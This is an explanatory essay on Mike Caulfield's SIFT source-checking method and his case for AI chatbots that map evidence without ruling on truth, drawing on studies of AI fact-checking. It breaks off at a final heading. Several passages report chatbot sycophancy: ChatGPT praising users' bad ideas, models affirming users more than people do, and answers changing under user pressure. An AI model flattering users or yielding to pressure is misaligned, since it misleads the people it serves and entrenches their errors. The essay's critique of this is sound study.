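# Mike Caulfield on using AI to support, not replace, human source checking

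## Who is Mike Caulfield, and what did he teach about checking sources before AI?

Mike Caulfield is an educator who teaches people how to check what they read online. He created SIFT, a four-step routine that many librarians and teachers use to introduce students to source checking. Since 2025 he has worked on how AI chatbots could help with the same task. He thinks a chatbot should gather the evidence on a claim, show where informed people agree and differ, and lead the reader to the sources, without ruling on who is right. Much of this view comes from his work before chatbots, when his students used search engines.

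Mike Caulfield has worked in educational technology since 1997, according to EDUCAUSE's *Mike Caulfield*, a biography written when he was director of blended and networked learning at Washington State University Vancouver. He later became a research scientist at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, where, according to The Conversation's *Michael Caulfield*, he led the rapid response to misinformation. *About*, on his blog, lists his current job as manager of Academic and Collaborative Technology at the University of Washington Bothell.

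Caulfield became known in the field through three works. His 2017 open textbook, *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers*, taught what he then called the Four Moves. He introduced the SIFT acronym in 2019. In November 2023 he and Sam Wineburg, an education researcher who had studied how professional fact-checkers work, published *Verified*, a guide to the same methods for general readers.

In 2021 Caulfield worked with Google and the Public Library Association to develop Super Searchers, a training programme built on SIFT. In the summer of 2025 Google funded further work to extend the programme to its new AI search pages. Caulfield discloses this funding in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* and adds that anyone who suspects it of swaying him underestimates how stubborn he is about SIFT. In November 2026, in *New AI Information Literacy Videos Released (starring, in part, me)*, he advised using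 Google's AI Mode for all investigations, saying that its free version is more consistent than its rivals'. He may well be right, but this recommendation is the main reason the Google funding matters to a reader.

### The four moves

The 2017 version told students to look for trusted work on a topic, find the original of a photo or claim, investigate the source, and "circle back" when a search was going nowhere. It also told them to make a habit of checking their emotions, because people readily share what stirs them. In May 2019, in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym*, Caulfield combined this habit and circling back into one move, Stop, because he had decided they were the same thing. The other three moves became Investigate the source, Find better coverage, and Trace claims, quotes and media back to the original context.

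The Stop step applies at two points. When readers reach an unfamiliar page, they ask whether they know the site and its reputation before reading on or sharing anything. If their checking later drifts into side questions, they stop again to recall their original purpose. Someone who only wants to repost an article needs far less checking than someone doing research.

Investigating the source means finding out who is speaking before listening to them. In *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, Caulfield uses the example of a dairy industry video about the benefits of milk. The industry may be right about milk, but a viewer who knows where the video came from will weigh it differently, and finding out takes about a minute.

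The third move, finding better coverage, is for cases where the reader cares about the claim and the source hardly matters. If a Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas have just become extinct, it may be quickest to ignore the foundation and look for the best reporting on koalas, or to scan several reports to see whether experts agree. The fourth move, tracing, is for material that has lost its original context, such as a clip of a fight that leaves out how the fight began, a real photo with a misleading caption, or a medical claim that cites a paper which may not support it.

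Caulfield calls what these moves do "recontextualizing". They sometimes expose a falsehood or a dishonest source, but in the vast majority of cases, he writes, they restore context that the web has stripped away, so that the reader can engage with the material properly. He was already putting context ahead of true-or-false rulings years before he took any interest in AI.

The moves are based on a practice that Wineburg and his colleague Sarah McGrew observed in professional fact-checkers and named lateral reading. The fact-checkers left an unfamiliar site almost at once, opened new browser tabs, and learned about the site from what others had written about it. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) recount in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* that college students tend to read "vertically", staying on the page and judging it by its look,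 logo, domain name, or whether it has an abstract and references. Historians rarely read laterally either, so scholarly training alone does not teach the habit.

### Why he rejected checklists

Many libraries also taught vertical reading. The best-known tool was the CRAAP test, a long list of questions about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. When Caulfield introduced SIFT, he expected people to ask whether it was just another checklist. He answered that SIFT is a narrow list of things to do, while CRAAP is a broad list of things to consider and rate, and that the longer list demands more of students' attention.

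Caulfield traces the older approach to its designers' assumption that information was scarce. Someone who received a chain email in 1995 could find out very little about it without a trip to the library, so it was sensible to ask whether it sounded like propaganda. Once a search took seconds, looking it up worked better than asking that question. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield gives a later example of the approach, a Facebook-sponsored guide called "E.S.C.A.P.E. Junk News" with four or five questions under each of its six letters. He accepts that such lists can work as a classroom exercise on kinds of publication, but he thinks it absurd to offer them for telling a national newspaper from a partisan rag, because Wikipedia will settle that in one step.

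Caulfield attached each source-checking move to a specific technique and kept shortening the techniques. He first told students to investigate a source by going to Wikipedia and searching for it there. After testing this on hundreds of examples, he cut it to a single Google search for the site's address followed by "wikipedia", as in "aclu.org wikipedia".

### Doing before thinking

In his fullest illustration, Caulfield imagines three groups of people trying to judge a report that leftist agitators set fire to a warehouse. The first group asks whether the language is emotional and whether the report seems like propaganda. The second has learned the marks of a good source, such as an editor or a particular funding model, and looks for them. The third has no training in what to think about, but its members have a few quick habits. They spend a couple of minutes finding out who published the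 report, what others know about the warehouse and the fire, and whether the quotations match their originals.

If the third group finds verified video of a protester dousing the building with lighter fluid and lighting it, they will see at once that the report may be true. If they instead find that people had been warning about the building's faulty wiring for months, the talk of arson will look like propaganda, and they won't need a lesson on propaganda to see that. The first two groups have only the report, which reads the same in both cases.

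Caulfield bases all his teaching on a principle he draws from this. In *Deep Background*, on the podcast *Teaching in Higher Ed*, he told Stachowiak that many of what teachers took for "critical thinking problems" were "critical doing problems". Students were thinking hard, but too early and with too little information. He described matching students' answers from before and after a course and believing he had mixed up the spreadsheet, because the same student seemed to have no idea what they were talking about in one cell and to be in a graduate seminar in the next.

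The warehouse story is a thought experiment in which Caulfield chooses what the searchers find, and it works because their discoveries are decisive and easy to interpret. A student who finds two conflicting economics papers also has more information, but may be no closer to a judgement. Caulfield partly concedes this. He says students are decent but not perfect at recognising a good source or a strong claim once they have information about it, and that some barely improved under SIFT. One of the strongest correlates his team found for this lack of improvement was basic reading comprehension, rather than students' beliefs or their scores on traditional media-literacy measures.

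In a SIFT lesson, the teacher shows the class an example, perhaps a news story from azcentral.com. Some students investigate the source while others look for more recent coverage. They then report what they found and how they found it, so students pick up techniques by watching one another use them. One student might say that the site belongs to the USA Today network and that they learned this from Wikipedia. The class then discusses whether its first impression has changed.

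### How much teaching it takes, and what trials found

The best SIFT courses Caulfield has seen lasted about seven hours and included a lot of practice. Two 45-minute sessions also helped, though less. He is scathing about experiments in which researchers show people the SIFT graphic for a couple of minutes and then measure the effect, because students have to practise small skills such as pulling search terms out of a headline.

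Two published studies of longer courses support him, though he was involved in both. He co-wrote the 2021 study by Brodsky and colleagues, which tested the Four Moves in a first-year civics course at a large public university in the north-eastern United States. Four instructors each taught at least one class with the new material and at least one with the usual civics lessons, so a gifted teacher could not account for the difference between the groups. The five classes that learned the moves had 136 students, and the four comparison classes had 94. The Four Moves classes had three sessions in weeks 4 and 5, three more on claims about immigration in weeks 7 and 8, and three online assignments. All students did a set of fact-checking problems in week 3 and again in week 10.

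On the second test, the students who had learned the moves were more likely than the others to read laterally and to judge correctly whether the material was trustworthy. They also reported using Wikipedia more, though they did not trust it significantly more. Brodsky and colleagues found that students who attempted more of the online assignments were more likely to benefit, while prior knowledge of media literacy made no difference. That fits Caulfield's emphasis on practice, although diligent students may both do more homework and learn more. The test came only weeks after the lessons, and the researchers left open whether the gains last.

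The larger study took place in Canadian middle and high schools, where 2,278 students took a course called CTRL-F. According to CIVIX, the Canadian civic-education organisation behind it, the course takes seven hours, and Caulfield co-designed its materials and trained its teachers. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (2023), Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues compared 316 of the students with 287 others who had the same teachers but did not take the course, and later retested 994 of the students who took it. Before the lessons, students said they preferred some lateral strategies, but they rarely used them, which is the gap between knowing and doing that Caulfield describes. Instruction increased both the preference and the use.

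CTRL-F's *The Evidence*, CIVIX's own summary, reports that students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% of the time after it. This is a large gain, but students who had just finished the course still stayed on the page about four times in ten.

These results come from tests in which students were told to check something. Goodsett (2026), in *Moving Beyond Willpower*, accepts that SIFT and lateral reading can be effective but objects that both require willpower at the moment of reading to overcome habit, bias, attachment to favourite online personalities, and the pull of algorithms. Goodsett wants librarians to help students redesign their information diet so that less rubbish reaches them. Caulfield's remedy is to keep the routine to 30 to 60 seconds and make it a habit, like brushing one's teeth. Neither trial measured whether students check things unprompted in daily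 life, so the results don't rebut Goodsett's objection.

### From search engines to AI

By the time *Verified* appeared, chatbots such as ChatGPT were competing with search engines. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind these chatbots, learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue, and it writes its answers the same way. An LLM doesn't look anything up on its own. In AI search, it also runs web searches and writes an answer that draws on the results and links to the pages it used. Google offers this in AI Mode and in the AI Overviews that appear above ordinary results. *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users* (Chow, 2026) reports that these two features are changing how people search.

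In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield compares keyword search with AI search, using the example of vitamin K and eczema. A keyword search returns a mix of blogs, research papers, Reddit threads and shops selling skin cream, and the reader has to work out what each one is after clicking. With AI search, the reader can ask whether to take vitamin K for eczema, get a paragraph of context first, and then ask for statements from medical associations only.

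Caulfield did not expect to like using AI to check sources. He and Wineburg had sent the final pages of *Verified* to their publisher a week before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they begged for six extra pages to cover it. When he first tried the chatbot for verification, it failed all his standard tests, and he told Panke in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets* that it was "junk" for that purpose. He was bothered by ordinary errors. For example, a chatbot asked where to vote might give the polling place from four years earlier or another state's identification rules.

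Around 2023, Caulfield noticed that LLMs could imitate the structure of an argument quite well, which seemed useful for teaching even if their facts were unreliable. Then the companies connected chatbots to search. He told Stachowiak that he began to wonder what would happen if a model applied its imitation of reasoning to search results, and found that it handled facts better than the average person does. He called this combination "scaffolded search". In about fifteen years of watching classes struggle with search, he had seen many students freeze in front of the empty box, unable to think of a keyword, whereas a chatbot would accept the whole claim. The chatbot was still weak at tracing, and he could find the origin of a historical photograph much faster by hand.

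Caulfield was experimenting with AI privately before he changed what he said about it in public. Teachers had been asking him since 2022 what "SIFT for AI" would look like, and he kept telling them that SIFT already covered it. In October 2024 he gave a keynote at an information literacy conference at Plymouth State. It went badly, which he blames on his own loss of interest, since he had come to talk about search and everyone else wanted to hear about AI. On the flight home he decided to work on AI seriously, and to say so publicly if it turned out to be useless. He found it somewhere between useless and useful. By March 2025 he had built Deep Background, a long prompt that instructs an LLM to research a claim, and in 2026 he published a draft of SIFT for AI.

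## Why does he want AI to map the evidence and not rule on what is true?

Caulfield made his case in *AI Is Not Your Friend*, an essay published in The Atlantic in May 2025. OpenAI had just withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT effusively praise users' bad ideas, reportedly including a plan to sell excrement on a stick. Caulfield thought the company could reduce the flattery without correcting the larger mistake of building chatbots that offer opinions at all.

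Caulfield's first premise is that training makes AI models sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter their users. AI companies refine their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. Caulfield infers that an opinionated chatbot will work as a "justification machine", a phrase he had already used for social media, where people can find a stream of apparent evidence for almost any view they hold. He expects chatbots to be more dangerous because they are more convincing and take less effort to use.

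Later research supports his point about the incentive to flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on personal dilemmas and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers were more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, so a company that trains on such ratings has a reason to keep the flattery. However, the experiments were about quarrels, and a model that takes a user's side in a quarrel may still correct that user about vaccines.

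### What he would have instead

To describe a better use of AI, Caulfield draws on Alison Gopnik, a researcher on cognitive development who calls LLMs "cultural technologies". She compares them to the printed book and the search engine, which pass knowledge from one person to another. Gopnik makes no recommendation based on this comparison, but Caulfield concludes that such a tool should have no opinions and should give people access to the opinions and skills of others. This inference is weaker than he makes it sound, because an encyclopedia is also a cultural technology, and its editors state as fact that the Earth goes round the Sun.

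His other model is the memex, a machine the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in The Atlantic in 1945. It would have let a researcher see the notes others had made on a document, with their connections and contradictions. Early versions of ChatGPT instead produced what Caulfield calls "information smoothies", blends of everyone's knowledge that nobody could trace to a source. Once chatbots could search the web and link to what they found, he thought the right prompting could bring them close to Bush's idea.

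So Caulfield proposes a rule, "no answers from nowhere", under which the AI should advance only views that it can link to the statements, theories or practices of identifiable people. If someone asks it to judge a business plan, it can explain how an investor would examine the plan, with sources, and add cases in which investors were wrong. Caulfield applies the rule even to matters of taste. If a user submits a haiku, the AI would explain how a formalist and an experimental poet might each read it, with links to poems of both kinds, but would not score it.

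Caulfield compares mapping the evidence to using a paper map. Turn-by-turn directions bring drivers to the right address, but many people who rely on them still don't know their city years after moving there. Caulfield accepts that trade-off for driving, but not for knowledge, except when the question is simple. He told Panke in August 2025 that anyone who wants to know how old Sharon Osbourne was when she married should just use Google. The map is for questions with some depth, which users have to recognise for themselves.

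### Understanding and the "answer box"

Caulfield's preference for a map rests on an unusual definition of understanding. In a footnote to *Comparing the wrong things*, a post from August 2025, he defines it roughly as knowing the structure and significance of the debate and evidence around a claim, rather than holding the approved belief. His example is the Dogon, a people of Mali who, in a popular story, knew of a star too faint to see without a telescope. He thinks someone who believes the story goes wrong less by believing it than by not knowing that researchers have studied the matter since the 1930s and that all their work weighs against it.

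By this definition, a reader can accept a correct verdict and understand almost nothing. The definition also changes how AI should be assessed. Caulfield objects to critics who find a mistake in a chatbot's answer and conclude that nobody should use the chatbot. He would compare what a person understands after using an LLM with what a similar person understands after an ordinary search, and he admits he doesn't know how the comparison would turn out.

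He takes this further in *Publishing-brain limits people's understanding of AI usefulness*, a post about people who hold every AI answer to the standard of a published article. He argues that most arguments, such as a case for having spaghetti tonight because the mince is about to go off, are provisional and never get published, and that rough evidence improves them. He writes that people who complain that AI is a bad "answer box" are accepting the companies' own account of what AI is for.

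The post's main example comes from a film podcast. Caulfield asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how Peter Jackson's *The Frighteners* fit with other comedies of the 1990s. Claude described a surge of "high-concept" comedies, films built on a what-if such as a hockey player joining the professional golf tour. Caulfield had heard this from other people too. He then had Claude use Wikidata, a public database, to calculate the high-concept share of comedies that three major studios released each year from 1986 to 2015. The share in 1996 was unremarkable. A striking collapse came after 2010, but even that depended on which films counted as high-concept, which gave him a better question to pursue.

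The example supports his view of research as a process, but it also exposes a gap in his rule. Many identifiable people believe in the 1990s surge, so even a well-sourced map of opinion could have repeated the error. Correcting it required counting actual films.

Many people ask AI to tell them what is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025.

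### How Deep Background applies the idea

In Deep Background, his long research prompt, Caulfield tells an LLM to look for sources that conflict and to sort the evidence using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into parts. The claim is what someone wants others to accept, and the evidence is what they offer for it. The warrant is the assumption, often unspoken, that connects the two. A rebuttal is a condition under which the claim would fail.

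Someone might claim that chess lessons raise children's marks in other subjects. The evidence might be that chess players get better marks, the warrant that chess caused the difference, and a rebuttal that stronger pupils join chess clubs to begin with. A fact-checker who looks only at the evidence could rightly call it true and still leave the reader misled. Caulfield told Panke that most misinformation works this way, with someone presenting a fact as proof of something it cannot prove once the context is known. This is perhaps his best argument against simple verdicts, and it would hold even if AI made no mistakes.

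After the first report, a user can type "another round" to make the model test its own findings, "source table" for an overview of the sources, or "context report" for a short summary. Caulfield ran the chess claim through the model himself, expecting it to be worthless. The research did go against the claim, but a section headed "Potential leads" pointed to promising effects on children's self-worth and confidence in their abilities, and he decided his question had been too narrow.

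Deep Background originally gave more of a verdict than this account suggests. In *Deep Background GPT Released*, his announcement of a free version in ChatGPT, Caulfield called it the world's best AI fact-checking tool. Its reports included a section called "what a fact-checker might say", and he told users they could scroll straight to it. By August 2025 he had removed that section because, he told Panke, people "get locked onto that". On his projects page, he now says that others have called Deep Background a fact-checking prompt, without mentioning that he also called it a fact-checking tool, and that he sees it as a "contextualization prompt" that leaves conclusions to the researcher.

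The reports no longer give an overall verdict, but they still contain many smaller ones in their lists of verified facts and corrections. Caulfield relies on such findings himself. In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, he describes checking a claim in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel ceremony. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had said this appeared to be wrong. Deep Background's answer was that Grokipedia was right. A second round turned up the likely source of the confusion, which was that the medicine prize is announced first but the physics prize is presented first at the ceremony. Caulfield checked the programme and then a video of the event. PolitiFact later confirmed the order with the Nobel Foundation and updated its article.

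He wanted an answer here, and he got a correct one. But the answer alone would have left him with a chatbot that disagreed with PolitiFact and no way to tell which was right. The distinction between the announcements and the ceremony explained the disagreement, and the video settled it.

### The case for verdicts

Early evidence on AI verdicts supported Caulfield's view. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT. The chatbot identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. ChatGPT's fact-checks also lowered belief in true headlines it had mislabelled as false and raised belief in false headlines when it was unsure.

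That chatbot labelled only 15% of true headlines as true, but newer systems do far better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search and opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. The researchers gave one a left-wing slant and the other a right-wing slant, and both still labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly.

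| The chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed the verdict whether it was right or wrong. A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a right one did good. Right verdicts were far more common, so readers gained on balance, and this was mostly true even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own. In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks also meaningfully shifted the accuracy of beliefs.

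The experiments by He and colleagues do not isolate the effect of the chatbots' verdicts, because the chatbots also supplied explanations and at least three sources. The researchers took all the false headlines from fact-checking sites, which the chatbots were instructed to consult where possible, so accuracy may well be lower on claims that no human has checked yet.

One experiment seems at first to support having AI map the evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions two AI advisers argued opposite sides, and in others one adviser argued a randomly assigned side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among people who heard both sides and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard one.

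But the single adviser was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time. The researchers' breakdown of the sessions implies that about 84% of judgements were correct when it argued for the truth, and about 37% when it argued for the falsehood. At those rates, a single adviser would beat the debate if it were right more than roughly 70% of the time. The chatbots that He and colleagues tested were comfortably above that mark, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different claims and models. If the only goal is for readers to end up with the right answer, a good enough adviser should probably just give it to them.

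Readers who doubt something true may have the most to gain from a verdict. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok called 19,042 of the posts true or false, and 51.4% of those true. Perplexity, checking a sample, agreed with most of these rulings. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish "true" verdicts, and Community Notes, X's system for corrections written by users, cannot display a note that only confirms a post. Someone who wrongly doubts a claim may need only to be told that it is true, and an overview of the controversy could increase the doubt. In He and colleagues' first experiment, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, though in the second it raised trust slightly.

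Greater accuracy therefore weakens one reason for withholding verdicts, the fear that readers will follow a bad one. It does little about the commercial reward for flattery, and it doesn't give readers the understanding that Caulfield wants. None of these experiments measured that understanding. The researchers recorded trust in a headline or a true-or-false judgement, but did not ask whether people could say what the evidence was or where experts disagreed. A one-word verdict also hides disagreement among experts, which is quite common. Wack and Warren report that when Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts, the fact-checkers agreed only 59.3% of the time.

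### The judgements inside a map

A map of the evidence can also mislead, because somebody has to decide what goes on it. Evaluative AI, a similar idea in decision-support software, presents evidence for and against each possibility and recommends none. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin complaint, where the software filters out unlikely conditions and then offers several plausible diagnoses with the evidence on each. The filtering is itself a judgement, and a doctor who never sees the discarded diagnosis can't question it. Caulfield's haiku example has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the AI chooses which schools of poetry to include.

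Readers have trouble noticing what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who examined an AI's moral reasoning detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented material. A map of the evidence can be lopsided without containing a false sentence, so it may be harder to check than a false verdict, which readers can look up and refute.

Linking to sources helps if readers open them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with the underlying documents one click away on the same screen. Participants cited the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and only three people never opened a document. When the AI gave no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% when it explained itself in prose. Every participant saw a verdict, so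 the experiment can't show what happens without one. But the results suggest a problem for Caulfield, because an AI's map of a debate is also several paragraphs of fluent explanation, and readers may stop there. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly found that AI-written explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers and miss more of its mistakes, while passages retrieved from the original document were a better compromise.

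A common criticism of maps of opinion is that they create false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. This often happens when journalists apply their good habit of hearing both sides to questions of fact. Including a false position can sway readers even when a correction accompanies it. A prompt that asks an AI to find conflicting sources risks the same problem, because someone on the web disagrees about almost any question.

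Current models may resist false balance better than one would expect. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how LLMs answer users who voice doubts about settled science, and found that the models did not respond with false balance. But those users only expressed scepticism. Deep Background is a harder test because it explicitly tells the model to find disagreement.

Caulfield partly answers this in the Atlantic essay, where he asks the AI to separate the points on which informed people hardly disagree from those they still argue about. On the Dogon, such a map would show that decades of research weigh against the story, and would not give it equal space. He also has no patience with people who want fact-checkers to give their views equal credence.

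This deals with false balance but lets verdicts back in, because saying that a question is settled, and who counts as informed about it, is a ruling on it. Under the rule that remains, the AI may report that astronomers reject a claim if it shows which astronomers and where they said so, but it may not reject the claim on its own authority. That is narrower than refusing to judge, and easier to defend. It would also change a good deal in practice, since only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

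## How does he tell people to check a claim with AI?

Caulfield realized that few people would pay for the better chatbots, and that even fewer would start a session by pasting in the 3,500-word Deep Background prompt. He returned to what had worked with SIFT, a few short habits that people can remember, and built them around Google's free AI Mode. Simmons University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI* reports that he presented three of them in a November 2025 keynote: "Get it in, track it down, follow up."

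To "get it in," the user gives the AI the whole claim and its context, in neutral words. Keyword search works best with a few well-chosen terms, but AI Mode does better with more text. Neutral wording matters because a user who asks AI Mode to show that something is true will get an answer slanted that way.

To track it down, the user picks one part of the answer and follows the links to an original source. Caulfield had audiences do this with a news story about a study of chocolate and memory. It often took two clicks, because AI Mode linked to a news page that linked to the paper. The paper's highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate.

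Following up means sending a second prompt, such as a request for evidence for and against the claim or for the latest information on it. He suggests students keep a file of follow-ups.

### The 2026 draft

In 2026 Caulfield reworked these moves into a draft he calls SIFT for AI.

| Move | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Stop and get it in | Puts the claim into the chatbot in the quickest way, without polishing the prompt |
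| Investigate the evidence | Asks follow-up questions about the evidence, and has the AI sort it |
| Find better sources | Asks for the kind of source the task needs, and asks about any unfamiliar ones |
| Track it down | Opens the sources and checks that the AI has reported them accurately |

When Caulfield first posted the draft, he wasn't sure he would adopt it. He later edited the post to call it a "parallel track" that he wants to try in classrooms while people keep using SIFT. In August 2026 he still labelled it a draft, and he had not yet matched each move to specific techniques the way he had for SIFT.

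Caulfield made the two middle moves by splitting an older one, "Find better coverage," which included both finding better sources and learning what other people said about a claim. With a search engine these were nearly the same task, because users learned what others said by opening other pages. An LLM can show users what others say before they open any pages, so he now treats the two separately.

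Caulfield also now has people do much of their source vetting before they click. He thinks that when people land on a bad page from a search, the problem is usually relevance, because they wanted one kind of source and got another. In his vitamin K example, they can narrow the results to the kind of source they want, ask whether a journal such as *Clinics in Dermatology* is well respected, and only then choose a link. This is lateral reading inside the chatbot. It's quick, but the same system supplies both the journal and the assessment of it, whereas SIFT sent readers to Wikipedia for an outside opinion.

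### Why he starts with the claim

SIFT let readers begin with either the source or the claim. Caulfield now tells them to begin with the claim every time, because they mostly no longer see the source. In 2017, posts often linked to a newspaper or website that readers could look up. Since then, Caulfield argues, platforms have demoted posts with outside links, publishers have put up paywalls, and short videos have spread claims without links. Many of the people who now fill the feeds are what he calls "news brokers", who repackage other people's reporting as their own.

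Caulfield compares a stranger who passes on a claim to a mailman. Someone who gets an anonymous flyer about oil company profits wouldn't ask the mailman what he knows about oil economics. Similarly, if a stranger in a video says that closing the Strait of Hormuz will cause a helium shortage and stop chip production, Caulfield would skip researching the stranger and go straight to checking whether the closure could have those effects.

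His figures come from October 2023, when he led a team studying how news of the Hamas attack on Israel spread on Twitter. Over three days, the six news sources with the most subscribers posted 298 relevant tweets, which drew 112 million views. The top seven accounts that existed only on Twitter posted 1,834 tweets, which drew 1.6 billion views. Almost all of these seven accounts shared information without sources.

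That is about 14 times as many views, though much of the gap comes from the Twitter-only accounts posting more often. Per tweet, they drew about 870,000 views and the news sources about 376,000. The figures cover only one platform during one crisis. Caulfield says that Bluesky still rewards people for sharing links, and that LinkedIn demotes links but still lets users follow experts and judge their expertise. On those sites, checking the source first may still be the quickest way to start.

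A science educator commented on his post that the evidence on a real scientific question is often too difficult for school students to follow, and that checking who was speaking had given them a place to start. Caulfield agreed that the lessons on sources had been the easiest and had built confidence. He added that the three later moves can come in any order, and that "Find better sources" may need a new name. When he checked the chocolate study, he asked early on whether the chocolate industry had paid for it, and the LLM found the paper's conflict-of-interest statement and answered no. His practice is therefore more flexible than "start with the claim, every time".

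### The Bowlero example

In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield works through a social media post about Bowlero, which owns bowling alleys. The post accused Bowlero of taking over family-run alleys and driving out their leagues. It connected this to *Bowling Alone*, in which the political scientist Robert Putnam used the decline of bowling leagues to illustrate how American community life had weakened.

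Caulfield pasted the text into AI Mode and didn't read the long answer he got. He treats the first answer as an initial exploration of the subject and discards it unless it happens to contain exactly what he needs. His next prompt was "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?"

The first answer had mostly restated the post's argument, but the second described a dispute. Critics say Bowlero is killing the soul of the sport to make money from parties, while the company and its supporters say its model is the only way to keep alleys in business. Caulfield also learned that league fees do seem to rise in many places after Bowlero takes over.

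Caulfield tried asking for the evidence without the first step of pasting in the claim. The result read more like advice on whether to go to Bowlero that evening, because the AI didn't have the post about Putnam and corporate ownership. Pasting in the claim supplies that context, even if the user doesn't read the reply.

According to the second answer, one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, while a 36-week league brings in about $50,000 a year. Caulfield found this fascinating, though "not quite apples-to-apples". The comparison is less fair than that suggests, because it compares a whole alley's Saturday with a single league, and an alley can host many leagues.

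Caulfield gives no source for either number, and he points out that many of the answer's citations were to Reddit. He writes that anyone who goes beyond idle curiosity should trace the figure, but that the purpose of the exercise was to understand the argument, not to establish a bulletproof fact. But the argument depends on the figure, because the AI used the $60,000 to support its statement that many alleys would probably close without casual bowling. If the real sum is much smaller, that defence of Bowlero is much weaker. Under Caulfield's own rule of "no answers from nowhere", the AI should not have given the figure without showing where it came from.

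### Wrong sources and invented ones

A first answer can be wrong even when the AI has summarised its sources faithfully. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes Caulfield's example of a photo that supposedly shows Shirley Slade, an American pilot of the Second World War. AI Mode usually handled the photo correctly but sometimes gave a wrong answer because it was accurately summarising mistaken web pages. Caulfield then asked for the evidence for and against the photo being of Slade. The new answer began with the claim that there was compelling evidence both ways, went through it, and concluded that the photo was a fake.

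Caulfield doesn't count the first answer as a hallucination. He wants to reserve that word for material an LLM makes up with no basis in any source, and he complains that people now use it for any error or imperfect summary, which makes it nearly useless. The two faults need different remedies. A follow-up can direct the AI past bad pages to better ones, but the surest way to find out whether the AI has invented a reference is to look for it.

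Errors in AI search often begin with what the AI finds. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports a test of models that could search the web, in which 38.8% of errors came from failing to retrieve the right material and another 32.7% came from sources that were on the right topic but had details that didn't answer the question. An evidence-focused follow-up has a fair chance of fixing these errors because it prompts the AI to look again.

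### "Above it, not in it"

Caulfield tells people to direct the AI rather than argue with it, and he heads his draft "Above it, not in it". He explained the idea to Stachowiak by comparing the AI to a small drone that maps unknown woods before anyone walks into them. The user decides where to send the drone next. When people argue with a chatbot instead, he sees them "sinking deeper and deeper".

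Caulfield thinks arguing with an AI can end in only two ways. If the AI changes its answer, users can't tell whether they were right or just pressured it into agreeing, a real risk with a tool that tends to flatter. If it keeps its answer, the argument achieves nothing. He makes an exception for simulations, such as a practice job interview, where the back-and-forth is the purpose.

In what he calls "a very minimal test", Caulfield found that "Are you sure?" works badly as a follow-up. Asking for reasons works better. In *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information*, he describes pasting a shop's current advertisement for a Blu-ray player into AI Mode, which wrongly insisted that the advertisement was old. He asked why. The explanation was also wrong, but it included the claims that the player dated from 2017, that LG had stopped making such players, and that this one might not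 support a picture format he wanted. He values these details, which may have saved him from a bad purchase, but they needed checking too because they came from an answer that was wrong on its main point.

A good follow-up gives the AI something to look for without hinting at the answer, because hints can make it much less accurate. When *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* altered questions to include false premises, GPT-5 got only 19% right, barely better than guessing among six options, while Grok 4 got 70%. Newer models have replaced both, but a user who asks *why* Bowlero destroyed league bowling is still assuming that it did.

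### How well do follow-ups work?

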